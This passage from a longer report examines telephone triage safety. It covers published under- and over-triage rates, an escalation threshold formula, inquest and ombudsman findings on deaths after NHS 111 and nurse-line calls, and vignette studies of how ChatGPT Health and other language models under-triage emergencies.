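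Researchers usually describe the accuracy of such decisions with three measures. They first choose a cut-off on the disposition scale, such as care within 2 hours, and treat anything at least that urgent as an alarm. With admission as the reference standard:

- Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients for whom the triage had raised an alarm.
- Specificity is the share of patients not admitted for whom it had raised none.
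- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that led to an admission.

Sexton and colleagues give the number of alarms at the 2-hour cut-off and the number of admissions that followed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from those counts.

| Care within 2 hours | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Alarms followed by admission | 6,503 | 3,592 |
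| False alarms | 63,925 | 16,392 |
| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 45.3% |
| Specificity | 29.8% | 82.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 9.2% | 18.0% |

Call handlers flagged far more of the patients who were later admitted, mainly because they flagged 71% of all patients as urgent. Clinicians raised about a quarter as many false alarms, and the patients they flagged were twice as likely to be admitted. But clinicians gave more than half of the patients who were later admitted a disposition less urgent than 2 hours. Many of these patients would have had an appointment within 4 to 6 hours, which may have been soon enough.

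With the cut-off at 6 hours, sensitivity for admission rises to 94.1% for call handlers and 81.5% for clinicians. Patients given less urgent advice than this were told they could wait until later the same day, see a doctor routinely or look after themselves. Sexton and colleagues treat patients admitted after such advice from a clinician as potentially under-triaged. They report 1,468 of these patients in the abstract but 1,477 in the results section. The percentages below use 1,468, which matches the reported sensitivity.

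Those 1,468 patients make up 1.5% of all 98,946 calls and 18.5% of the 7,931 patients who were admitted. The first error rate is useful for estimating how many such cases a service will have to deal with. The second is closer to the chance that the service will miss a seriously ill caller. The first rate could fall without any improvement in triage if more people phoned about colds.

The pandemic data allow a third way of calculating the error rate. Among callers whom NHS 111 advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 310 died or needed organ support. They made up 0.8% of all callers in the study, 25.8% of callers who died or needed organ support, and 1.3% of callers who received the less urgent advice. The last figure matters most to a caller who has just been told to stay at home.

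Not all of the 1,468 English cases were mistakes. Hospitals discharged about 63% of these patients within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. Others had probably followed the clinician's advice to see a doctor that day, and the doctor had then sent them to hospital. Sexton and colleagues therefore also checked how urgently emergency department staff had classified the patients on arrival. Of 3,003 patients whom staff placed in the two most urgent categories, clinicians had given 493, or 16.4%, a disposition less urgent than 6 hours. At least one of the two definitions applied to 1,725 calls, or 1.7% of the total.

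The arrival categories also show how hard it is to recognise the sickest patients by phone. Call handlers had asked for care within an hour for 52.5% of those 3,003 patients, compared with 46.5% of all emergency department patients with a recorded category. For clinicians, the figures were 23.2% and 19.0%. So among patients who reached an emergency department, neither group had been much more likely to choose the fastest dispositions for the sickest than for patients overall. This may be partly because patients' conditions changed on the way, or because emergency departments classify patients inconsistently.

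The comparison between the two steps is slightly unfair to the call handlers, because patients heard the clinician's advice last and presumably acted on it. Attendance therefore tends to confirm the clinician's disposition, as it did with the coin. This probably explains part of the clinicians' lead in predicting emergency department visits, where their positive predictive value at the 2-hour cut-off was 46.0%, compared with 20.7% for call handlers. It cannot explain the clinicians' lower sensitivity, because the same bias tends to raise their sensitivity.

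The data also leave out many of the call handlers' decisions, because callers sent straight to emergency care (around 24%) or given self-care advice (15%) rarely reach the second step. The study therefore mostly omits the clearest emergencies that call handlers caught and the patients they wrongly told to stay at home. Sexton and colleagues conclude that call handlers' triage should not stand alone because it would send too many people to urgent and emergency services. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that the clinician's review makes patients safer. At every cut-off, clinicians missed more of the patients who ended up in hospital than call handlers did.

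### Clinicians, short calls and nights

Which clinician called back mattered more than any patient characteristic. Sexton and colleagues estimated how much the 253 clinicians differed after adjusting for patients' age, sex, main symptom and neighbourhood deprivation, and for the time of day and length of the call. The odds of potential under-triage, as judged by admission, were about 16 times as high for a clinician near the high end of the range as for one near the low end. If a typical clinician under-triaged 1% of calls, those near the low end would under-triage roughly 0.25% and those near the high end roughly 4%. The odds were also 5.6 times as high at one of the three provider services as at another.

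All of these clinicians used the same software. In their earlier analysis of Odyssey calls, Sexton and colleagues found that a quarter of clinicians chose a disposition of 6 hours or sooner in fewer than 38% of their calls, while another quarter did so in more than 70%. A gap this wide suggests that a caller's disposition can depend heavily on which clinician takes the call, although unrecorded differences between patients may explain some of the variation.

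More experience with the program did not clearly reduce under-triage. Clinicians with more than 2,500 calls in the data had higher odds of under-triage than those with 1,000 to 1,800, although the overall pattern across experience levels could be due to chance.

When the researchers used admission as the standard, the odds of potential under-triage were 1.66 times as high for calls of under five minutes as for calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes. A clinician who hurries may leave some of the program's questions unanswered. However, the difference disappeared when the researchers used the arrival categories instead.

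The odds of under-triage were 1.71 times as high for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. as for afternoon calls, again with admission as the standard. In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues found a similar pattern by a different method. A panel of doctors listened to 405 Danish calls about abdominal pain in patients aged 30 or over, whom the researchers considered high-risk because the same pain can come from a stomach bug or a heart attack. The panel judged 13.2% of the night calls under-triaged, compared with 6.4% of day and evening calls.

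Tired staff are one possible explanation. Services also have fewer appointments at night, which may make staff stricter about who gets one, and people who call then may be sicker. The Danish assessors knew when each call took place, which could have influenced their verdicts. Still, two studies with different reference standards found a difference in the same direction, so a service has good reason to check its night calls separately.

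### Why published rates run from 0.04% to about half

The lowest estimate of under-triage and one of the middling ones both come from Copenhagen's medical helpline, 1813. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) searched the records of 937,056 calls from 2014. They counted a call as potentially under-triaged only if the helpline offered no home visit, emergency appointment or hospital admission; the caller phoned the emergency number for an ambulance within two hours; and the ambulance took the patient to a hospital that admitted them. After excluding psychiatric calls, children's fever seizures and some others, they had 327 calls left, which they report as 0.04%.

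These criteria miss patients who wait three hours, take a taxi, go through a family doctor or die at home. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may be too strict for estimating the true rate. The denominator also includes the roughly 60% of callers who were offered some kind of in-person care and so could not meet the first criterion. Excluding them would roughly double the rate, to 0.09%.

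Graversen and colleagues had a panel of doctors listen to calls to the same helpline in 2016. The panel judged that 3.7% of nurses' calls and 6.1% of doctors' calls were under-triaged to a clinically relevant degree. At the other service, where family doctors triaged without decision support, the figure was 7.3%. These rates leave out mild under-triage. Including it raises the nurses' rate to 10.3% and that of both groups of doctors to 17.8%, so the measured rate depends on how large an error has to be before it counts.

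The nurses more often sent people for care they did not need. Their rate of clinically relevant over-triage was 9.1%, compared with 4.3% for the family doctors. Their calls were also longer, averaging 4 minutes 44 seconds against 2 minutes 57 seconds. The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of training, working conditions or the extra time, because the nurses and the family doctors worked for different organisations.

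A study can also miss errors because of which patients it examines. *Factors associated with undertriage in patients* (Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used the records of a company in Tokyo that sends doctors to people's homes. Its nurses had decided that 19,759 patients needed to be seen within 1 or 6 hours, and the visiting doctors found that 263 of them (1.3%) needed an ambulance. When the researchers left out patients whom the doctors thought could manage with over-the-counter medicine, the same 263 made up 2.4% of the remainder. Neither percentage includes patients whom a nurse had told to stay at home, because no doctor visited them and could discover that the nurse had been wrong.

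The rate also depends on the mix of cases. Huibers and colleagues pooled studies and found that staff safely handled 97% of ordinary calls from real patients and 89% of highly urgent ones. With simulated high-risk callers, the average fell to 46%, so staff under-triaged about half of them. Individual simulations ranged from 9% to 100% safe. The pooled studies date from 1989 to 2009 and covered nurses, doctors and other staff, so the average is a poor guide to the safety of any current nurse line.

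The Dutch simulation shows how misleading an overall score can be. Staff gave the right disposition in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. But four of the seven cases needed only self-care advice, so someone who recommended self-care to every caller would have scored 57%. In the 153 calls where the patient should have been seen that evening, staff offered this 17 times, and the researchers could find no clinical reason for seven of those offers. In the calls about a boy who had hit his head, staff gave the right disposition 2% of the time. Across all seven cases, they asked an average of 21% of the questions that the researchers considered obligatory, and sometimes misjudged the answers.

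In tests on written cases, errors can't come from unasked questions, because staff are given all the facts. Vainio, Soininen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, cite a Dutch test in which staff underestimated the urgency of 17.1% of cases and overestimated it in 19.3%. These cases differed from those in the simulated calls, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with missed questions causing many of the errors in the calls.

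| Study | Calls or patients in the denominator | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamst-Jensen and colleagues | All calls in a year | Ambulance call within 2 hours, then admission | 0.04% |
| Inokuchi and colleagues | Patients due a visit within 1 or 6 hours | Visiting doctor calls for an ambulance | 1.3% or 2.4% |
| Sexton and colleagues | All calls with two triages | Admission after advice less urgent than 6 hours | 1.5% |
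| Graversen and colleagues | Random calls to nurses | Doctor's verdict on the recording | 3.7% |
| Graversen and colleagues | Calls about abdominal pain, age 30 or over | Doctor's verdict on the recording | 7.9% |
| Sexton and colleagues | Admitted patients only | Admission after advice less urgent than 6 hours | 18.5% |
| Huibers and colleagues | Simulated high-risk calls | Less urgent than the scripted answer | 54% |

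The Danish audio review is probably the best guide to how often nurses using decision support make errors in ordinary calls, because it used random calls and assessed the decisions themselves. Its 3.7% error rate includes errors that the doctors thought unlikely to have severe consequences, so the rate of dangerous errors should be lower. But the panel could not detect a danger that never came up in conversation, and results from simulated callers suggest that this happens often. The rate also comes from a single service in 2016. An AI system's error rate is comparable only if it was measured on similar callers, with the same reference standard and cut-off.

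### How likely an emergency must be before escalating

Even with perfectly measured error rates, deciding which of two services is better requires judging how bad each kind of error is, because one service may have less under-triage and the other less over-triage. The same judgment determines when a nurse or a program should escalate, which means giving the more urgent of two dispositions.

Let p be the probability that a caller has an emergency. If the nurse escalates and there is no emergency, the cost is C_over, which includes the patient's wasted night and the place taken in the queue. If she doesn't escalate and there is an emergency, the cost is C_under. The expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C_over, and the expected cost of not escalating is p × C_under. Escalating is better when the second is larger, which happens when

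p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a service judges a missed emergency to be 50 times as bad as a needless visit, its threshold for escalating a caller is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. Among 1,000 callers who each have a 3% risk, escalating everyone produces 970 needless visits. Keeping everyone at home misses 30 emergencies, which is as bad as 1,500 needless visits, so the service should escalate. At a 1% risk, escalating everyone produces 990 needless visits and keeping everyone at home misses 10 emergencies, equivalent to 500 needless visits, so it should not escalate.

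The calculation can also start from a threshold and find the ratio it implies. In the earlier chest pain example, the fictional service sent an ambulance to anyone with a risk above 5%, which amounts to treating a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as a needless ambulance. Many people would find that ratio too low. With a ratio of 50, the sweating caller with a tender chest and a 2.5% risk would get an ambulance after all.

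The same reasoning applies to the two rounds of English triage. At the 2-hour cut-off, clinicians raised 47,533 fewer false alarms than call handlers but missed 2,911 more patients who were later admitted, which is about 16 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. On these figures alone, the clinicians' triage was better only if a missed admission is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients went home within a day, so most of these misses were probably much less serious than a missed emergency, and the figures do not show that the clinicians' triage was worse.

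A ratio of 50 would roughly support NHS 111's sorting of callers with suspected COVID-19. Those who got an ambulance or urgent assessment had a 5.6% risk of death or organ support, above the 2% threshold, and those given less urgent advice had a 1.3% risk. Within the second group, the risk was 0.7% for callers told to look after themselves and about 2%, at the threshold, for those waiting for a non-urgent COVID-19 assessment. These are averages, and some callers in each group would have been on the wrong side of the threshold. The formula also assumes that escalating prevents the harm. If a hospital could not have helped some of these patients, C_under should cover only the harm that earlier care would have averted.

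After NHS 111 began using a new version of its questions in June 2020, during the study, sensitivity rose from 73.2% to 85.7% and specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. Marincowitz and colleagues note that the acceptable level of risk is subjective, and that clinicians and members of the public differ in how much they will tolerate. The harm from errors also depends on circumstances, since a needless visit does more damage when the emergency department is full.

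Nurses seldom state a risk threshold, but clinicians using the same software differ widely in the dispositions they choose, which suggests that they apply different thresholds. A probabilistic program needs an explicit numerical threshold for each step on the disposition scale. Callers with the same estimated risk then get the same advice at any time of day, but a badly chosen threshold affects every call.

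## How a wrong disposition harms patients

The formula for deciding when to escalate assigns the same value, C_under, to the harm from every missed emergency, but the actual harm varies enormously. Most patients whom a nurse line under-triages recover anyway or reach a doctor in time, but a few die. A wrong disposition injures a patient only if the patient has a disease that worsens during the delay and nobody corrects the mistake early enough.

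A fictional example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 callers need hospital treatment within hours, and a service under-triages 100 of them. Fifty of the 100 get worse, but phone back or go to hospital on their own in time to avoid lasting harm. Of the other 50, 10 suffer lasting harm. If better safety-netting brought 75 of the 100 back in time, the number harmed would fall from 10 to 5, even if triage did not improve.

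The disease determines how long a patient can wait. In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and more muscle dies the longer the blockage lasts. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat for fuel, which turns the blood acidic, and vomiting dehydrates the patient. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can drop fatally low. Jeremy Hunt, then England's health secretary, told MPs that emergency departments should start the right antibiotics within 60 minutes of identifying signs of sepsis, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016). In the first two cases below, the disposition allowed up to six hours for a call back about a child with sepsis.

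### One wrong answer on a nurse line

Sam Morrish, aged three, fell ill in Devon during the flu epidemic of December 2010. Two family doctors saw him on consecutive days and sent him home, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *An avoidable death of a three-year-old child from sepsis*. On the second evening he vomited again, and his mother phoned NHS Direct, the largely nurse-led line that preceded NHS 111.

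The first person she spoke to noted "lots of dark brown blobs" in the vomit and passed the call to a nurse, who opened the correct protocol, for vomiting toddlers. One of its questions was whether the vomit contained blood. Mrs Morrish described brown lumps and "glutinous" strands, a description that should have suggested blood, but the nurse recorded "no". If she had recorded "yes", the software would have directed her to send Sam to an emergency department as soon as possible. Instead she made a non-urgent referral to Devon Doctors, an out-of-hours service. The rest of the night went as follows:

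- **About 6.45 p.m.** Devon Doctors received the referral.
- **7.12 p.m.** A doctor phoned. Mrs Morrish was looking after her other son and could not answer in time, and the service had withheld its number, so she did not know who had called.
- **8.52 p.m.** She phoned Devon Doctors, but nobody logged the call.
- **9.08 p.m.** She told a call handler that Sam had vomited black liquid. The handler did not tell a doctor.
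- **9.38 p.m.** She arrived with Sam at a treatment centre, as advised, and had to stop a passing nurse to get help.
- **10.01 p.m.** A doctor saw that Sam's life was in danger, and staff called an ambulance.
- **About 10.30 p.m.** Sam reached hospital, where doctors soon prescribed antibiotics.
- **1.30 a.m.** A nurse gave him the first dose.
- **Shortly after 5 a.m.** Sam died.

The ombudsman found that he would have survived with appropriate care, but held all four organisations responsible, including the family doctors and the hospital. The nurse's "no" delayed his care by roughly three hours, and the hospital then delayed it by another three. The description "non-urgent" from the call was also one reason no doctor at Devon Doctors tried the family again until 9.19 p.m.

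The software would have given a safe recommendation if the nurse had entered the right answer, but the ombudsman's criticism went beyond the data entry error. The nurse knew that Sam had a fever, was breathing fast and shallowly and had not passed urine since mid-morning, so she should have used her own judgment to get him seen sooner, even with a "no" on the screen. She also recorded a definite answer about a rash without exploring it, and did not ask whether Sam, who was asleep, could be woken.

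### Second contacts that failed

William Mead, aged one, died of sepsis in Cornwall in December 2014. His mother had phoned NHS 111 the day before. She recounted in The Independent that she was told he did not need emergency treatment and that she would get a call within six hours. A doctor phoned after three hours. Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, told MPs that the doctor thought William could stay at home until morning because he was sleeping peacefully. His parents found him dead just after eight the next morning.

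Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reports that NHS England's investigators found NHS Pathways, the software behind the call, not sensitive enough to signs of sepsis, such as a sudden fall in temperature. According to a summary in Healthcare Leader, they also thought the call handler should have probed more and asked a clinician for help. But the service had trained its handlers not to depart from the script. The investigators also criticised the vague safety-netting advice and the lack of shared records, which meant the doctor who phoned could not see the details of William's many recent appointments. Over several weeks, family doctors had failed to recognise his chest infection.

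Heidi Alexander, the opposition's health spokeswoman, told MPs the investigation had found that a doctor or nurse taking the first call would probably have seen the need for urgent action. That may be right, but the doctor who phoned three hours later did not see that need.

NHS England (2016) then added a question to the software about cold extremities in severely ill young children. It also made attendance at an emergency department within an hour the least urgent disposition for babies under one who were cool, cold or clammy with no other symptoms. William had turned one, so this second change would not have covered him. NHS England also wanted handlers to check that callers found the disposition reasonable, which gives a worried parent a chance to object.

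In Hannah Royle's case, the second call raised the urgency, but not by enough. Hannah was 16, had a severe learning disability and could not speak. Her father phoned NHS 111 at 3.15 p.m. on 20 June 2020 because she was vomiting. The service told him a doctor would be in touch within 12 hours. At about 6 p.m. her mother phoned to say that Hannah could not keep fluids down and that her belly was "tight as a drum". Her mother suspected a blockage. The call handler used the abdominal pain protocol, got three "not sure" answers and consulted a clinical advisor, who told him to ask more questions. He then asked Hannah's mother to drive her to an emergency department.

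Hannah's stomach had twisted and filled with fluid. Her heart stopped in the car, and her mother gave her CPR until they reached the hospital. Doctors restarted her heart and surgeons untwisted her stomach, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died on 1 July. In *Regulation 28*, the coroner, Henderson (2021), attributed her death to natural causes contributed to by neglect, and found that a prompt ambulance or earlier admission would have avoided the delay in resuscitating her. The emergency department was the right destination, but nobody in the car could treat her on the way.

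Henderson criticised almost every part of the service. Both handlers had misapplied the protocol and failed to recognise a complex case, and the advisor, a nurse, had no relevant emergency department experience. The abdominal pain protocol did not distinguish well enough between the many possible symptoms. The service also made no allowance for disability when handlers completed the questions. This is particularly dangerous when a patient cannot say where the pain is, because "not sure" may be the only honest answer.

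Sandra Finch, 44, died of ketoacidosis after waiting too long for West Midlands Ambulance Service to follow up her call. She had type 1 diabetes and used an insulin pump. She told the service that she was getting sleepier, had been vomiting and had high blood glucose. The software put her in category 3, on a scale where category 1 gets the fastest ambulance. A clinician had to review the call before the service would send an ambulance, but the review team was short of staff and had no time limit for reviews. The team phoned her ten hours later and, when she did not answer, put her back in the queue. More than five hours after that, it raised her to category 2 and sent an ambulance, whose crew found her dead.

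Finch had called an ambulance service, but nurse-line patients waiting for a clinician to phone back face the same risk. The coroner (Serrano, 2023, *Sandra Finch*) faulted the software's rigid questions, and clinicians at the inquest agreed that Finch belonged in category 2. They also believed she would not have died when she did if an ambulance had come within the time allowed for category 3, so the wrong category alone would probably not have killed her that day. She died because the service left her in the queue and treated her silence as a reason to wait rather than as a possible sign that she had lost consciousness.

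### Disputes over the software's share of the blame

Investigators do not always agree on whether the software failed. In July 2024, the parents of Oliver Shelley, 17, phoned 999 and said they feared meningitis. He was vomiting and not fully conscious, and had a rash that did not fade under pressure. The call handler could not decide which symptom to enter as the main one in NHS Pathways, and asked for help finding a meningitis protocol. The call lasted an hour and ended with a promise to phone back within 20 minutes, but the service phoned after an hour and 41 minutes. By then Oliver's parents had driven him to hospital, where he died that night of meningococcal septicaemia, a form of sepsis.

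In *Oliver Shelley*, the coroner, Henderson (2026), blamed both the lack of a sepsis protocol and the handler's limited abilities. NHS England (2026), which makes the software, replied that the handler could have chosen behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache. Each would have led to a question about whether Oliver could carry out normal activities, then a question about the rash, and then a category 2 ambulance. It said more than 100 protocols contain this check. Its training also tells handlers to get clinical help at once if they cannot identify a main symptom.

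NHS England's account is plausible, although it has an interest in defending its product. Even on that account, the design has a weakness, because the handler had to pick a main symptom before reaching the questions that would have led to an ambulance being sent. A caller with only a rash might have fared better than one with four alarming symptoms. Choosing a protocol was also the weakest step for the chatbot TriageMD, so replacing the handler with a language model would not necessarily solve the problem.

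The software's role is clearer in the case of Theo Tuikubulau, a three-year-old who died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother told call handlers that he was struggling to breathe and that his lips looked slightly blue. Her description produced a category 1 response in MPDS, the program used by Devon's 999 service, but a category 2 response in NHS Pathways, used by the local 111 service. NHS England acknowledged that Pathways did not ask about blue lips or skin, so the sign did not trigger category 1. A 111 handler who followed Pathways correctly could therefore send a slower ambulance than a 999 handler given the same description. In *Theo Tuikubulau*, the coroner (Wiltshire, 2026) raised this difference as a danger to future callers but did not present it as the cause of Theo's death.

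The wording of questions can also confuse callers. Alexander Davidson, 17, who died in 2018 after developing sepsis, had struggled to understand the medical terms that 111 call handlers used, according to HSJ's *Another coroner warns of future deaths if action is not taken*.

People took all of these calls using software that followed written rules, so the cases don't show how often a language model or a probabilistic engine injures callers. Such a system could still fail at the same points, for example by classifying brown lumps as "no blood" or by sending a patient to a queue that nobody is watching.

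### What claims and incident reports add

Studies of claims and incidents cover more cases in less detail. Sweden's national nurse line normally handles about 5 million calls a year (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021, *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct*). A 2015 study counted at least 33 malpractice claims since the line opened in 2003, according to *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis* (Poots, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews research on phone triage safety. Even if all 33 claims were about calls made in a single year at the current volume, that would be about one claim per 150,000 calls. Doctors who listened to recordings of Danish calls judged that nurses had under-triaged 3.7% of them, which implies that very few errors lead to a claim.

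Another Swedish study analysed 426 incident reports. Swedish researchers have described communication failure as the most common cause of adverse events. They see particular risks in incomplete information and in speaking to someone other than the patient. According to *Thriving at work as a mediator between nurses’ structural empowerment*, interviewees also cited stress, fatigue and understaffing as contributing to malpractice claims.

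In the Netherlands, a third of all patient-safety incidents at out-of-hours family doctor services involve phone triage, Smits and colleagues report. Dutch research cited by Poots and colleagues puts the rate of "calamities" at 6 in 100,000 overall and about 30 in 100,000 for chest discomfort. The higher rate makes sense, since chest discomfort may be the first sign of a heart attack. Together, the overall rate and the Danish error rate imply roughly 600 under-triaged calls for each known calamity. This comparison is crude because the countries, staff and definitions differ, but it suggests how much patients depend on luck, mild illness and second contacts to avoid serious harm.

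American researchers have looked for harm in patients' later records. One study of calls about children, also included in the review by Poots and colleagues, found 56 under-referred patients and one death within a month.

When Dutch staff took simulated calls from actors, they often went wrong because they never asked the decisive question. In the investigated deaths of Sam, Hannah, Oliver, Theo and Sandra Finch, the caller had already told someone about a major warning sign, and the service did not respond urgently enough. These cases do not show that ignored warnings kill more patients than unasked questions, because a family that gave a clear warning has more reason to complain. Investigators can also hear that warning on a recording, but they cannot tell from it what a better question would have revealed.

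### The framework of contributory factors

Poots and colleagues wanted to help investigators look beyond the person who made the mistake. They reviewed 96 articles published over the 20 years to April 2022 and extracted every factor that the articles linked to the safety of phone triage. They then sorted these factors using SEIPS, an existing model that treats healthcare as a system of people, tools, tasks and surroundings, and ended up with 91 factors in seven categories.

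| Category | Articles | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | 47 | 21 | Severe symptoms |
| Person taking the call | 39 | 17 | Seeking a second opinion when in doubt |
| Tools and technology | 35 | 17 | Malfunctioning equipment |
| Organisation | 30 | 9 | Staffing |
| External environment | 30 | 11 | Demand for the service |
| Task | 28 | 11 | Complex symptoms |
| Physical environment | 6 | 5 | Noise |

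An investigator could find factors from most of these categories in Sam Morrish's case. His mother was caring for a second child when the doctor phoned, and she could not return the call because the number was withheld. The nurse recorded the wrong answer, Devon Doctors had no guidance to help call handlers alert a doctor, and the flu epidemic had increased demand. Retraining the nurse would have fixed only one of these problems, and replacing her with software would have left most of the others in place.

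The numbers in the table reflect what researchers chose to study, so they do not rank the causes of harm. Noise, for example, may matter more than its six articles suggest. Only five of the 96 articles used data on actual adverse events, and only two focused on staff without clinical qualifications, even though such staff took several of the calls described above. Investigators can best use the framework as a checklist, but it cannot predict which services will injure patients. The reviewed articles also predate ChatGPT, so the technology category may lack problems specific to language models.

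### The harm from over-triage

Over-triage, or directing patients to more urgent care than they need, also harms people, although it is rarely possible to identify them. Patients may worry about a disease they don't have and pay for travel or treatment. According to research reviewed by Poots and colleagues, over-triage adds to anxiety and costs, often at hours when services are least able to cope, and overuse of ambulances may delay help for people whose lives are in danger.

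A modest error rate can still affect many callers. Doctors found that Danish nurses gave a disposition clearly more urgent than needed in 9.1% of calls. At that rate, Australia's Healthdirect helpline, which takes about 3,900 calls a day, would make the same error with about 350 callers a day.

Emergency departments can have little spare capacity. When Sam Morrish arrived at hospital, the emergency department had 23 patients and five nurses, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Learning from mistakes*. Two nurses were needed to calculate a child's dose of antibiotics. The hospital did not include crowding among its several explanations for the three-hour delay. Still, each patient who does not need to be in such a department takes up the time of the same few nurses.

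Attempts to prevent over-triage can also be dangerous. A clinical review before sending an ambulance can keep crews available for the patients who need them most, but Sandra Finch died while waiting for such a review. A service that adds this step needs enough staff to review urgent cases quickly.

Crowding also affects what callers do. Hannah Royle's father phoned 111 instead of 999 because he did not want to burden the ambulance service during the pandemic. Other callers may stop trusting the line after over-triage sends them to hospital unnecessarily, and could then ignore correct advice later. Loss of trust could help explain why 30% to 40% of callers in some studies did not go to the emergency department when told to, but their reasons cannot be determined from those figures.

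Inquests only put pressure on services to send more babies to hospital, because coroners investigate the death of a baby who stayed at home and not the cases of healthy babies who waited all night in a hospital. NHS England's new rule for cool or clammy babies may well have saved lives, but it will also have sent some healthy babies to emergency departments. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many babies it saves and how many it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

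### Why services rarely learn of the harm

For most calls, a nurse line's involvement ends when the caller hangs up. Smits and colleagues report that 47% of patients in the Netherlands who get phone advice have a follow-up contact. The others may have recovered, ignored the problem or died, and the call record doesn't show which. A low number of known injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Most callers have minor illnesses, so serious harm would be uncommon even with poor triage, according to an American study quoted by Poots and colleagues.

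Sam Morrish's death shows how easily a fatal error can go unnoticed. Devon Doctors learned of the death the same morning, but only because one of its doctors was working at the hospital. Nobody contacted NHS Direct until March 2011, more than two months later, and the first emails went unread for up to three weeks because the manager responsible was on leave. She then had the call reviewed, and the reviewer found that the nurse should have made the referral urgent.

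According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, the coroner had seen no need for an inquest, and a child death review had concluded that the death was expected. In May, Sam's father obtained the recording of the call, compared it with the nurse's computer record and told NHS Direct that they did not match. Anyone reading only the computer record would have seen a "no" to blood in the vomit and a disposition that followed from it.

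Information can also fail to reach the hospital. After the death of Chloe Ellis, a coroner noted that she had completed an NHS online assessment that raised the suspicion of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but that the hospital's clinicians could not see it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Chloe Ellis*, 2025). Clinicians who cannot see the assessment may miss a correct warning, and are also poorly placed to tell the triage service when its advice was wrong.

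In the debate on William Mead's death, an MP asked how many other cases NHS 111 had misdiagnosed. Hunt began his answer with estimates for the whole health service: about 200 avoidable deaths a week from all causes, and about 12,000 a year from sepsis.

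## The disposition errors AI systems make

Nurse lines seldom learn which of their dispositions were wrong, so most of the evidence about AI errors comes from vignettes, short written cases for which researchers decide the right disposition in advance. Most of these tests use general-purpose chatbots rather than the software that nurse lines run. The larger recent models recognise most of the emergencies in the vignettes. When they miss one, they usually recommend care within a day or two instead of immediately. They also send many people for care they don't need, and often give advice before asking for the facts it should depend on.

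### Missed emergencies

The best-known result concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. People type in their symptoms, and no clinician checks the reply. The result still matters to nurse lines because Healthdirect Australia plans to trial triage inside ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days after ChatGPT Health launched. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, and the researchers ran each one in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from other people about the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. When the right answer was clearly the emergency department,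 it chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each condition was presented with and without measurements such as blood tests. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. When given his test results, ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

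The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. That is plausible, but two conditions are weak evidence for it. Pooling the two sets of emergencies would cut the miss rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

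One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the published *Peer Review File*, adding that real patients would not write such prompts. The reviewer also said that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete descriptions probably made the results optimistic. OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt instructed the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask a follow-up question.

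In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much the evaluation format mattered. They gave the same four emergency vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
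| Original prompt without its answer rules | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

Much of the 50% came from how the replies were scored. When asked about ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. Two AI judges had to assign each reply a single urgency level, and they usually chose 24 to 48 hours. A nurse who gave this advice by phone would wait for the reading and then decide. However, the study design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

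The exception was the asthma patient without test results, whom the models under-triaged in most runs whatever the format, including 8 of 12 with the original prompt. The physician who audited the replies did not agree that the patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. The most consistent failure in both studies is therefore partly a disagreement about the reference standard, and 52% is a poor estimate of how often a language model would miss an emergency on a nurse line.

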